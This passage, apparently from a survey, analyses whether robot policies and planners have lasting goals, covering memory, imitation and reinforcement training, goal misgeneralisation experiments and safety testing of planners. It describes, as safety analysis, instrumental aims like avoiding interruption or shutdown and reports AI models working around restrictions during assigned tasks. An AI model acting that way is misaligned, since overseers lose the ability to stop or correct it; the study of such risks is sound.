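*Learning to Live* (AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026) aims for a robot to know a building better on its hundredth day than on its first. Its system watches continuously, and a small model selects which moments to store in memory. In one use the paper describes, the robot notices that someone often takes a snack, offers to fetch one at a later meeting, and does so if the person agrees. The robot makes the offer without a command, but a separate agent model or a standing rule sets the conditions it watches for. The paper tests the integrated system more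 modestly, by replaying 24 hours of video from a real robot and then having the system answer questions about the day.

At present, the longest-lasting memory tends to be outside the policy. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes a system that stores users' preferences and "persistent instructions" in text files. An assistant model retrieves them when they seem relevant and sends the robot a structured request. The design prevents the stored text from directly influencing low-level control. *NavHarness* (2026), a system for robot navigation, writes a recovery note when a search ends unfinished and passes it to a new attempt at the same goal. Such notes let a robot resume interrupted work even if the policy that moves it has no memory, which is one reason to consider the policy and its planner separately.

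A stored request to clean every Wednesday is a supplied goal that lasts for months. It isn't yet a persistent objective of the policy, because deleting it from the memory file would end it. It weakens the safety argument, though, which depends on supplied goals expiring within seconds. Memory lets a system keep such a request, but doesn't make its choices sensitive to consequences a week away. A system with both the stored request and that sensitivity would have some reason to make sure it was still running on Wednesday.

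Keeping information useful for weeks also takes more than storing it. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated households in which one resident fell ill, recovered and, in the 50-day version, fell ill again. The robot had to find objects that moved with the resident's routine. In some versions a language model rewrote a set of notes every night, and others kept the raw record of where the robot had seen each object. For the objects that changed rooms, a simple rule based on past sightings chose the right room 59 percentage points less often on the first day of the first illness than just before it. When the illness returned, the drop was only 31 points. For one of the systems that relied on notes alone, the drops were 51 and 48 points, so it had kept little of use from the first illness.

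The notes recorded where objects had moved but not the reason. Of the 426 notes that placed an object in a room it had moved to during the illness, none mentioned that anybody was sick. When Wang and Srivastava told one system about the illness, it correctly predicted where the resident's things would go, but in seven of eight runs a later rewrite removed the illness from its notes. Routine rewriting might also remove a goal that was stored only in such notes, even if nobody had decided that the robot should drop it.

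## What training gives the policy to aim at

If a policy has a lasting objective that nobody supplied in words, training must have put it in the network's weights. How likely that is depends on what the policy is scored on during training.

### What imitation scores

Imitation learning searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,\ell,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)\big]$$

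Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of demonstrations. Each entry pairs an observation $o$ and a command $\ell$ with the action $a$ that the demonstrator took. If the policy gives that action a probability of 0.5, the entry contributes −0.69 to the score, and at 0.9 it contributes −0.11. (Flow-matching policies have no easily computed likelihood, so the squared error takes its place.)

Neither measure takes outcomes into account. If a demonstrator fumbled and dropped the cup, the policy scores well for predicting the fumble.

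The policy may still have learned an aim. The demonstrators wanted the cup, so their hands went wherever it was. If the cup's position varies enough between recordings, the simplest way to predict the hand's movement may be to locate the cup and steer toward it. A network that did this would have copied part of the demonstrators' aim.

In a narrow dataset, a policy that ignores the command does almost as well as one that uses it. The conditional entropy of the command given the image limits how much information the command can add. *APT* (2026) shows that this entropy also limits how much a policy can lose by ignoring the command. If one command accompanies a scene in 99 per cent of recordings and another in 1 per cent, ignoring the command raises the lowest achievable loss by at most about 0.08 bits. *APT* argues that training tends toward ignoring the command because that rule is simpler.

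### Behaviour off the demonstrated path

A policy that has the aim behaves differently from one that copies the movement only when the copied movement no longer produces the outcome, as in the example of the box in front of the cup.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six VLAs in such a situation on five LIBERO-Object tasks. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, kept the command the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the models almost always closed it where the requested object had stood in training. π0.5 usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

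The team also requested a different object in the same scene. Three models still went to the location from the scene's original task. The other three, π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5, responded to the new words, but they went to where the newly named object had been in its own training scenes. For these models, the command selected a familiar location more than an object. Jiang and colleagues had found that π0.5 mostly went for the scene's original object, perhaps because the two studies used different scenes and commands.

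To find out why π0.5 sometimes succeeded, Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside it. The command can influence the movement through the image, by changing the vectors for image patches, or directly, when the action module uses information from the words. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. It reached the object in 0 trials when they blocked the route through the image, and in 64 when they blocked the direct route. In the original scenes, the policy without the direct route still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

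π0.5 therefore contains a tendency to go to the named object wherever it is, and a stronger tendency to go to a remembered place. Both led to the same spot in the demonstrations, so the imitation score gave little reason to prefer one to the other. When the researchers amplified the first and subtracted the second while the robot was working, success with moved objects rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Imitation had taught the policy something of the demonstrators' aim, but that aim still depended on the name in the command.

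### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning does score outcomes, so it is a more plausible source of a preference for one. Physical Intelligence applied it to a VLA called π\*0.6 in November 2025. The method, Recap, repeats a cycle that Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe:

1. The robot attempts a task, such as making espresso. In some attempts a person watches and takes over by remote control to correct mistakes. People then label each attempt a success or a failure.
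2. The label determines the reward. Each tick before the end costs 1, a successful ending costs nothing more, and a failure brings a large penalty.
3. A second network, the *value function*, learns to predict the total reward still to come from the observation and the command. In successful attempts, this total is minus the number of ticks remaining.
4. The software calculates whether each action turned out better than expected. This difference is the *advantage*.
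5. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with an extra piece of text in its input: "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. Human corrections always get the positive label.
6. When the robot is put to work, the software supplies the positive label every time.

The advantage over $N$ ticks is

$$A = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N},\ell) - V(o_t,\ell)$$

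where $r$ is the reward and $V$ the predicted total. Suppose the value function expects success in 400 ticks and, 50 ticks later, in another 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, so the robot is 50 ticks ahead of schedule, or one second at this robot's control rate.

The policy itself still learns by predicting recorded actions:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o,\ell) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid I, o,\ell)\big]$$

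Here $I$ is the advantage label and $\alpha$ is a weight. The outcome affects the policy's training through that label.

The final policy completed more than twice as many espressos and difficult laundry items per hour as a version that had learned from the same kind of demonstrations but had not practised, and it failed about half as often. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on every task except the difficult laundry. In a separate test, the researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often made the earlier policy fold it incorrectly, for instance with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Training on scored outcomes can therefore remove a habit that remains after imitation.

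It also extends the consequence horizon. Recap does not discount later rewards, and the tasks have time limits of 200 to 600 seconds, so an early movement can get credit for a success minutes later. This brings the policy closer to the sensitivity to instrumental value that Butlin requires of an agent.

Success always means success at the instructed task. Folding a shirt gets a good label when the command is to fold it, but would get a bad one if the command were to hang it up. The policy and the value function, which ranks situations as better or worse, both receive the command. The value function isn't needed after training. The policy could have learned similar rankings, but it can act on the positive label without them.

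Later systems keep this dependence. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts Recap to GR00T for humanoids in shops, and the deployed policy still takes the instruction as an input alongside the fixed positive label. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, learned from attempts by Recap-trained specialists, each annotated with its speed and quality. According to Ai and colleagues, this single model matches the specialists at laundry, espresso and box building. Recap's reward had a fixed preference for speed, but operators can specify the speed and quality they want in π0.7's prompt.

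### Training on many goals at once

*Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning* makes the dependence on the command explicit. The trainer draws a goal $g$ at random, gives it to the policy as an input, and scores the attempt by that goal. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, write the objective as an average over goals:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{g}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, g)\Big]$$

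Someone who sets out for the supermarket and passes the dentist on the way has also produced a successful example of "walk to the dentist" and a failed example of "walk to the office". Since the goal doesn't change how the world responds to an action, the trainer can replace the goal afterwards and recalculate the rewards, which is called *goal relabelling*. The most common version, *hindsight experience replay*, picks a goal that the attempt achieved, so a failed attempt at one task can be used as a successful example of another. Matthews and colleagues update their network for every goal at once. With 512 goals, this slows learning by only 34 per cent compared with updating for one.

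Relabelling makes reinforcement learning resemble imitation. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (Zhang and Stadie, 2022) points out that any attempt is an imperfect demonstration of how to reach the state it ended in. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to VLAs. When a robot fails, a vision-language model describes what the robot did accomplish. If the robot put the wrong object in a bowl, the attempt becomes a successful example of putting that object in the bowl.

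A policy trained this way learns that the milk in the bowl is a success under one command and a failure under another. That works against a fixed preference for milk in bowls. More generally, if $p(g)$ is the frequency of goal $g$ and $J_g$ the policy's success at it, training tries to raise

$$J = \sum_g p(g)\,J_g$$

Suppose a policy succeeds at 90 per cent of its tasks and then acquires a fixed aim of keeping dishes out of the bin. If a fifth of the commands require putting a dish in the bin, its average success rate falls to 72 per cent, so training will push against the aim. This is a better argument against persistent objectives than the fact that the commands are short, because it applies to what is in the weights.

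The same calculation shows the argument's limit. If only one command in a thousand conflicts with the aim, the average falls by 0.09 percentage points, which is easy to miss. If none does, the average doesn't fall. For example, an aim of getting the milk into the basket would not lower the average on a dataset where every command in a scene with milk was to put the milk in the basket.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the intended goal with a *proxy goal*, which calls for similar behaviour in most of training. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training situations in which pursuing the proxy can lead to a poor result, and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which training may fall short of the best possible score, on a scale from 0 to 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, a policy that pursues only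 the proxy can count as adequately trained. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

### CoinRun

In the classic demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end. The levels varied in other ways, so the network had to learn to deal with new obstacles. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the player generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

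Reaching the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, and the network learned to go right. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the player went through it all 114 times it got there. The value function's estimates, however, were highest at the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the value function had learned different substitutes for the coin, which is a reason not to assume that a robot policy aims for the states rated highest by the value function that helped train it.

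Later work examined how much variety prevents the error. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and showed that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level taught the network to find it anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports correct behaviour from a network that continued to learn in the changed levels without receiving rewards there. Sometimes more variety is needed. In three maze games, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training needed the proxy and the intended goal to be separated in about 1 per cent of levels in one game, and about 10 per cent in the other two. A training method that seeks out levels where the policy falls furthest short of the best possible result usually needed fewer.

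Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such networks have consistent preferences. They trained 108 networks to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, trained some of them in a second stage to reach another object, and then offered them pairs of objects. For each network, a single score per object predicted which of two objects it would reach more often, with 89.7 per cent accuracy on pairs not used to calculate the scores. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage didn't reward. VLAs also go through several stages of training. Recap starts each round from the pretrained network, which keeps tendencies from building up in the weights over successive rounds of practice but doesn't remove those left by pretraining.

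The maze networks received no commands, so whatever they pursued had to come from the weights. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn et al. studied networks that could receive some goals explicitly but not others. These networks generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and subtle features of the scene seemed to influence which one. So a goal input doesn't necessarily determine on its own what a network pursues.

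### Robots that choose the familiar object

The robots that keep taking the ketchup when someone asks for the milk fail for a similar reason.

| | CoinRun | VLAs in familiar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning | Mostly imitation |
| What coincided in training | The coin and the end of the level | The scene, the command, the object and its place |
| Change in the test | The coin moves | The command changes or the object moves |
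| Typical behaviour | Gets past new obstacles to the end of the level | Goes to the familiar object or place |
| What helps | Random coins in some levels | Other tasks in the same scene, or fewer visual cues to the task |

The remedies are also similar. Two demonstrations of an alternative task were enough to redirect π0.5 in most of Fang and colleagues' trials. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) removes visual cues to the task during training, which encourages the policy to follow the instruction. In both cases, the scene no longer shows which behaviour is right, just as the end of the level no longer showed where the coin was once its position was randomized.

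The CoinRun player reached the end of levels it had never encountered, past obstacles in new arrangements, whereas the arms mostly repeated a reach they had learned, and some closed on empty air. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for this difference in competence. They compare the probability of a path $\tau$ if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, with its probability if it comes from a device following a fixed rule, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. The policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but the first probability is higher on average. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent, compared with 7 per cent for a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

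Moving an object can't show whether a robot arm has memorised a reach or has a goal of getting to the object's old place, because either would take the arm there. To distinguish them, a test would also have to start the arm from an unfamiliar position or put an obstacle in its way. Robot results so far show that the conditions for goal misgeneralisation are common in robot data, but they don't show a robot pursuing the wrong outcome by new means. Such behaviour may become more likely as developers move from imitation to reinforcement learning in varied scenes. *VLA-RFT* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) already reports that a VLA trained by reinforcement learning in a learned simulator recovers from failures and tries again.

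### Aims that help with every command

Training on varied commands may even reward some fixed aims. An empty gripper, a clear worktop and a charged battery help with almost any household task. If one of these conditions raises the score under most commands, training favours movements that bring it about, whatever the current command is. This is instrumental convergence produced by training, and it doesn't require the policy to infer why a charged battery is useful.

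A second game from the 2021 study shows how a policy can learn to pursue a means as if it were the goal. In Keys and Chests, the player earns a reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. Langosco and colleagues then tested the player with twice as many keys as chests. It still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had. This is the closest experimental parallel to a robot that learns to pursue something merely useful for its own sake, but it comes from a small game with one fixed goal and no commands.

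The length of a robot's training episodes limits which useful actions training rewards. Recap scores one attempt at one task, and each attempt lasts at most ten minutes. At 50 ticks a second, a one-minute detour to a charger would lose 3,000 points and gain nothing unless the battery was about to run out, so this kind of training penalises charging in advance. If the score instead covered an eight-hour shift of assorted commands and the battery lasted four hours, the same detour would make another four hours of work possible. It would then raise the score under almost any mix of commands.

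Human interference could affect what a policy learns even in a short episode. If raters labelled every interrupted attempt a failure, movements that kept the arm out of people's reach could receive positive labels. Developers can avoid this by leaving interrupted attempts out of the data.

The current limit on episode length may not last. Developers who want a robot to run a household for weeks have a reason to score longer stretches of its behaviour. If they do, training would start to reward aims that it now penalises.

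## The outside planner and where the goal lies

Developers can have a robot do a long job without giving its policy long-term aims, because a planner can hold the overall task. This doesn't establish that the goal lies in the planner, since planners also get their tasks from outside and the division between planner and policy differs in almost every system.

### Packing a suitcase with two models

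*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a Google DeepMind technical report, traces the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London" through a planner (Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5) and a VLA. With the user's permission, the planner retrieves the travel itinerary and a recent weather forecast and works out which clothes would be suitable. It then writes a plan of commands, such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage", and sends them to the VLA. The planner also checks that each step has succeeded before moving on to the next command, and it can change the plan if something goes wrong.

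The planner calls the VLA as a *tool*, which is a function that a language model can use by writing a request for it. The planner can also call web search, so fetching a forecast and packing a jacket work in much the same way. In both cases, the planner outputs text and later receives a result.

The user never mentioned a jacket. The planner produced that command by combining the request with the forecast, and it would have chosen other clothes for a sunny week. The planner therefore works out subsidiary goals, as the robot in Dennett's thought experiment does. The VLA receives the command without the reason for it. If the user cancelled the trip while the arm was reaching into the wardrobe, the arm would carry on until the planner sent another command.

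The planner's check for success is a good reason to locate the goal in the planner, because it determines when the robot stops attempting a step. Suppose the jacket slides out of the suitcase just after the gripper lets go. The robot goes back for the jacket if the planner detects this, but if the planner wrongly classifies the step as complete, the robot goes on to the socks, and nothing in a basic VLA would make it return.

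Physical Intelligence's Hi Robot divides the work in the same way but runs its planner much more often. Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, split demonstrations into skills such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", most of which last between one and three seconds. The planner writes a command for one such skill, and the policy turns it into movement:

$$p(A, \hat\ell \mid I, q, \ell) = p^{\text{hi}}(\hat\ell \mid I, \ell)\;p^{\text{lo}}(A \mid I, \hat\ell, q)$$

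Here $\ell$ is the user's request, such as one for a vegetarian sandwich without tomatoes, and $\hat\ell$ is the short command. As before, $I$ stands for the images, $q$ for the joint positions and $A$ for the action chunk. The request appears only in the planner's factor, so the policy never receives it.

Hi Robot's planner runs again after one second or as soon as the user says something, whether or not the current skill has succeeded. Each time, it writes whatever command fits the request and the current images, so during a three-second grasp it may write the same command three times. If the user says "that's not trash" while the arm is reaching for something, the planner runs at once and can send the arm elsewhere. After an interruption such as "leave it alone", the user can tell the robot to go back to what it was doing.

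The planner receives only the images and the user's words, so it starts afresh every second, much as the policy does with each chunk. The robot keeps making the sandwich because the software keeps supplying the request. The planner also learned by imitation. Shi and colleagues gave a vision-language model the images and the label of a recorded skill, and had it generate a request that could have preceded the skill. For picking up a KitKat, the request might be "Can you get me something sweet?" The planner then learned to predict the skill from the images and the generated request.

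Hi Robot's planner is therefore also an instruction-conditioned network, one level up. If the policy has no goal because its command comes from outside and lasts only as long as something keeps sending it, then the planner has no goal either. The robot would then work for several minutes toward making a sandwich without any of its parts having a goal. That is possible, since a whole can have properties that its parts lack, but the claim that the goal is in the planner needs a better defence than that the policy's commands come from outside it.

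### Planners that compare outcomes

Some planners provide such a defence, because they choose commands by predicting what the commands will bring about. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *τ0-VLA*, describe one that runs a search whenever its first choice of command has low confidence. A proposal model writes several candidate commands. For each candidate $z$, a world model $W$ generates an image $\hat o$ of how the scene would look afterwards, starting from the present image $o$. A value model $V$ then scores the result:

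$$\hat o = W(o, z), \qquad v = V(\ell, z, \hat o)$$

The search keeps the best candidates, generates further commands from the imagined scenes, and scores those too. If it proposes three commands at a time, keeps two and looks two steps ahead, it generates nine imagined scenes, three for the first step and six for the second. A final model uses the surviving sequences to write the command that the policy receives.

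On a table covered with dirty dishes, for example, the candidates might be "wipe the table" and "carry the plates to the sink". The imagined scene after wiping still has plates in it, so a good value model would score it lower for the task of clearing up. Scoring subtasks by their imagined results is consequentialism in Ngo's sense, which a basic VLA lacks. The search also has a consequence horizon, equal to its depth in subtasks. Cai and colleagues tested the system on cleaning rooms, making tea, preparing meals and collecting laundry, in episodes of up to 12 minutes.

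The value model takes the user's task $\ell$ as an input, so the same imagined scene, with the plates in the sink, would get a low score if the task were to lay the table. The planner therefore has much more of the machinery for pursuing goals than the policy does, but its design doesn't make it favour any one outcome under every task.

### Where "outside" begins

In the suitcase example, the planner's command "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" still takes more than one movement. Gemini Robotics 1.5 has a thinking mode, in which the VLA writes text before it outputs actions. It breaks the command into steps of a few seconds, such as "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe", and can break these down further into phrases such as "move the gripper to the left". This text becomes part of the input the VLA uses to produce its movements.

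Google DeepMind found that thinking considerably improved the VLA's progress on jobs with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour. In one published trace, the VLA's text moves from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in a white bag and then to picking up a water bottle, so the VLA also tracks to some extent which steps are complete. The trace first assigns the bottle to the right hand and later to the left. So in thinking mode, the policy itself writes the short commands that were assumed, in the argument against goals, to come from outside.

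π0.5 can do something similar. It first predicts a subtask in words from the overall task and the images, and then generates actions for that subtask with the same network. Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, accordingly group it with policies that developers train as one system with an intermediate step of reasoning. The equation for Hi Robot also describes π0.5, except that one set of parameters computes both factors.

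For π0.7, Physical Intelligence went back to a separate planner, which shares the policy's architecture. The policy's input can include both the overall task ("peel vegetables") and the current subtask ("pick up the peeler"). A planner or a person can supply the subtask, or the operator can leave it out. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 only the instruction "take out the trash", and it carried out the whole job. Toasting a bagel wasn't in its training data, so a person talked it through the steps.

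| System | What writes the short command | How that relates to the network that moves the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 with ER 1.5 | The planner | A separate model, though both derive from Gemini |
| Hi Robot | The planner | A separate network that began as the same 3-billion-parameter model |
| π0.7 | A planner, a person or nobody | The planner is a separately trained network of the same design |
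| π0.5 | The policy | The same network at an earlier step |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 in thinking mode | The policy | The same network, in text that it adds to its own input |

Coaching can move a command from one row of this table to another. To teach π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person tells it what to do at each step. Physical Intelligence can then train a copy of π0.7 on the record of that session to predict the next instruction from the images, the task and the earlier instructions. This copy becomes the planner, and the robot can do the job without the coach. If the policy receives the same words in the same scene during coaching and afterwards, it gives the same movements the same probabilities. So any goal the policy has while carrying out those words can't depend on whether a person or a network produced them.

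Whether a command comes from a different network is a poor test of whether it comes from outside the policy. An engineer could copy π0.5's parameters onto a second computer and use one copy to write subtasks and the other to move the arm. The subtasks would then come from a different machine, but the robot would behave as before, and it would be odd if the change had taken a goal away from the policy. Treating one run of a network as outside another has the same problem, since the location of a goal would then depend on how the software schedules its computations.

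It is more useful to say a goal comes from outside when it comes from a different party. The user has interests of their own, can be wrong about what to ask for, and may have to answer for the results. A second copy of π0.5 has none of these traits. By this standard, the request to pack the suitcase comes from outside, and "pick up the rain jacket from the wardrobe" comes from inside, whichever of the machine's networks writes it. In practice, a person's control over the robot depends on which of these texts they can replace and whether the robot's behaviour changes when they do. A user of π0.7 can replace the overall task and the subtask separately.

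### What Gemini Robotics ER 2 adds

Google DeepMind's planner of July 2026 draws an unusually sharp line between planning and movement. Its product page, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, says that the model plans a task and then hands the movement over to "any given" VLA. The model can work out the next step while the robot carries out the present one, retry a failed step, use Google Search and Google Calendar, and divide a job between robots according to what each can physically do. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that its longer tasks involve hundreds of decisions. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, present video understanding, tool use and work with several robots as its main advances.

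When two robots share a job, such as one holding a bag open while the other fills it, no single policy has the whole task in its input. If one robot breaks down, the planner can in principle give its part to the other. The overall goal therefore does not depend on a particular policy or body, although the planner still needs a robot to do anything physical.

ER 2's checks on its own progress are still unreliable. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces Google DeepMind's benchmark figures, in which ER 2 was right 82.4 per cent of the time about whether a robot in a video had succeeded. If that rate applied to every step of a ten-step job, with one check per step and independent errors, ER 2 would get all ten checks right about 14 per cent of the time. A wrong answer may only make the robot repeat a step needlessly, but it can also make the robot stop pursuing something the user still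 wants. On a harder test, which sorts each moment of a task into one of five stages of completion, ER 2 scored 57.4 per cent.

### Swapping the parts

Developers can replace planners and policies separately, which allows an experiment that is impossible with an animal. They can keep the request and the scene fixed, replace one component, and observe whether the robot now works toward something else. A lower success rate isn't enough to show that it does. Suppose a robot used to pack the rain jacket in 80 per cent of attempts and now does so in 40. If the new failures are dropped jackets and missed grasps, the replacement is less skilful, but if the robot is neatly packing umbrellas instead and leaving them there, the replacement has changed what the robot pursues.

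Google DeepMind's tests of ER 2 come close to such an experiment. The company had each of two planners direct a human operator who steered a robot by remote control, a VLA on a real robot, and a VLA in simulation. Utomo gives these scores for how well each planner directed them.

| Planner | Human operator | VLA on a real robot | VLA in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 63.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
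| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 74.0% | 60.0% | 42.9% |

With the real VLA, the newer planner raised the score by 11.4 percentage points. Keeping ER 2 and replacing the real VLA with a person raised it by 14 points. The scores measure success at the assigned tasks, so both changes made the system better at those tasks. The scores don't separate types of failure, so the failures could include an occasional change of target. Utomo suggests that the human operators did better because they could recover from bad grasps and fill in what an instruction left out.

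Removing the planner altogether is a more drastic change. Cai and colleagues ran their low-level policy both with the full planner and on its own, with the whole task as its only command. The planner substantially raised the success rate. Since the policy had the same task in both conditions, the planner mostly helped the robot complete it, by choosing the right subtask at the right time. They point out that a robot can carry out a subtask perfectly even when it is the wrong one.

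Planners do determine the intermediate aims. A planner that couldn't look up the weather might not tell the VLA to pack the rain jacket, and the same VLA would then pack the suitcase differently for the same request. Planners can also differ in how much they leave to the policy. Chen and colleagues trained a VLA on nearly two million synthetic commands. Some name a task ("put the carrot in the pot"), some name a movement ("move left"), and some give the image coordinates of a point to grasp. They then controlled this VLA with two planners. One was a vision-language model they had trained for the purpose, and the other was an off-the-shelf model that learned which kind of command worked from the results of its earlier ones. Each planner could pursue the same task through quite different commands.

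If somebody secretly gave the planner another task, such as leaving room in the suitcase for a parcel, the policy would carry out the resulting commands like any others, because nothing in its input would show that the purpose had changed. So replacing or adding to the request changes the outcome the robot works toward. Replacing the planner can change the steps, and replacing the policy usually changes only how well the robot carries them out.

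The exception is a policy with a strong scene habit. In a scene where π0.5 learned to fetch the ketchup, it would mostly fetch ketchup even when the planner told it to fetch the milk, whereas another policy might bring the milk. Because the failures concentrate on one wrong object, replacing the policy does change what the arm goes for. A planner that checks for success would still reject the ketchup and repeat its command, perhaps many times. The planner would be working toward the milk and the arm toward its usual spot, so nobody could describe the robot as pursuing a single outcome.

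The human operator also shows a limit of the test. Operators have goals of their own, but these don't show up in the table because the operator sets them aside and follows the planner. If a component makes no difference to what the system pursues, it isn't directing this job under these conditions, but it may still have goals. The same is true of a VLA in that position, although there is much less independent reason to think it has any.

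### A tool, a joint agent or a limited agent

Some people would say that the goal belongs to the user and the whole machine is a tool, which fits the suitcase case fairly well. The user wants to go to London, gives permission to use the itinerary, and can redirect the robot at any time. In the swaps, too, the overall outcome followed the request. But the user doesn't have to know about the rain jacket, or even be in the room while the robot goes back for it. And when a user says "that's not trash", the robot is still trying to clear away an object the user wants left on the table. A defender of the tool view can call this a malfunction, but if somebody moved the object, a capable robot would probably follow it and throw it away anyway, and knowing the user's wishes wouldn't help anybody predict that.

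The planner calls the VLA as a "tool" in the software sense, which describes how the planner sends its requests, whatever receives them. Google DeepMind's human operators filled the same position without becoming tools, so the term doesn't support the tool view.

Another view is that the planner and policy together form the agent. Google DeepMind's product page for Gemini Robotics 2.5 encourages this view by saying that its VLA and reasoning model "operate as one powerful and versatile system". The combination keeps a task for minutes, tries again after failures and drops steps that no longer serve the task, so it has a reasonable claim to commitment in Bratman's sense. Treating the two as one agent also explains how Hi Robot can work toward making a sandwich although its planner and policy both start afresh at every run. The stored request provides continuity, the planner turns that request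 into commands, and the policy's movements change the scene that the planner receives next.

It is hard to say where such an agent ends. If the VLA is part of the agent because the planner calls the VLA, the search engine that returned the weather forecast should be part of it too. Counting only components that store something about the task would exclude a basic VLA, which stores no more about the suitcase than the search engine does. A more workable rule is to include whatever an observer must track to predict how the robot will respond when something goes wrong. On a long job, that means the stored task, any written memory such as MEM's, the planner and the policy. An observer can ignore the search engine once it has returned its answer. Under this rule, the boundary depends on the observer's convenience, which Dennett would accept and Barandiaran and colleagues would not.

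The remaining view is that the policy is a limited agent in its own right. How plausible this is depends on the command. If the planner writes "put the carrot in the pot" and somebody moves the carrot, a competent policy follows it without needing a new route from the planner. If the command is "move left and close the gripper", the policy should close the gripper wherever the movement ends, even if the carrot has moved. In that case, only the planner is pursuing the carrot. At the other extreme, π0.7 can take out the trash from a single instruction. It then does most of what a planner would otherwise do, so it has a better claim to agency than a VLA that receives a new command every second.

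Treating planner and policy as one agent gives the best predictions of what the robot will do over the next ten minutes. Treating the policy as a limited agent helps over shorter periods, or when the command leaves a lot for the policy to work out. The tool view is mostly useful for deciding whose job this is and who is responsible for it. None of these views requires the policy to have an objective that outlasts the command. The joint agent keeps its objective when its subtasks change, but in current designs it would lose that objective if the software deleted the stored task.

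### Moving the safety problem to the planner

A critic can reply that if the goals are in the planner, the policy's harmlessness is beside the point, because all the worries about power and self-preservation apply to the planner instead. This is largely correct. A planner's task lasts for minutes and involves many decisions, with information carried over between them, so most of the premises that made the policy look safe are false of the planner. The planner also has broader knowledge than the policy. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for ER 2, states that the planner builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and can take in up to 128,000 tokens of text, images, video and sound. It can also run code. If any part of the robot could work out that being switched off would prevent it from finishing the job, it would be the planner.

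A goal supplied by someone else can be enough to make a planner treat a restriction as an obstacle, as with Russell's coffee robot. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had sometimes worked around restrictions during tasks that people had assigned, instead of stopping. The report concerned software tasks, so it isn't evidence about how often a robot's planner would do this. However, robot planners increasingly come from the same kind of general-purpose model.

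Google DeepMind has therefore moved some of its safety testing to the planner. Parada describes a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, that measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. ER 2 must also stop the robot when somebody comes too close, so the component with a task to finish is also responsible for interrupting it. Utomo reports that ER 2 scored 93.0 per cent on a test with people within one metre, compared with 51.1 for ER 1.6. The model card tells users not to rely on ER 2 for safety-critical work.

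Checks on the policy can't easily make up for a bad planner. A harmful job can consist of harmless-looking steps, such as picking up a bottle and pouring from it into a glass. Hi Robot's policy receives only the current step and not the long-term goal, so it lacks the information it would need to distinguish serving a drink from poisoning someone and to refuse the latter.

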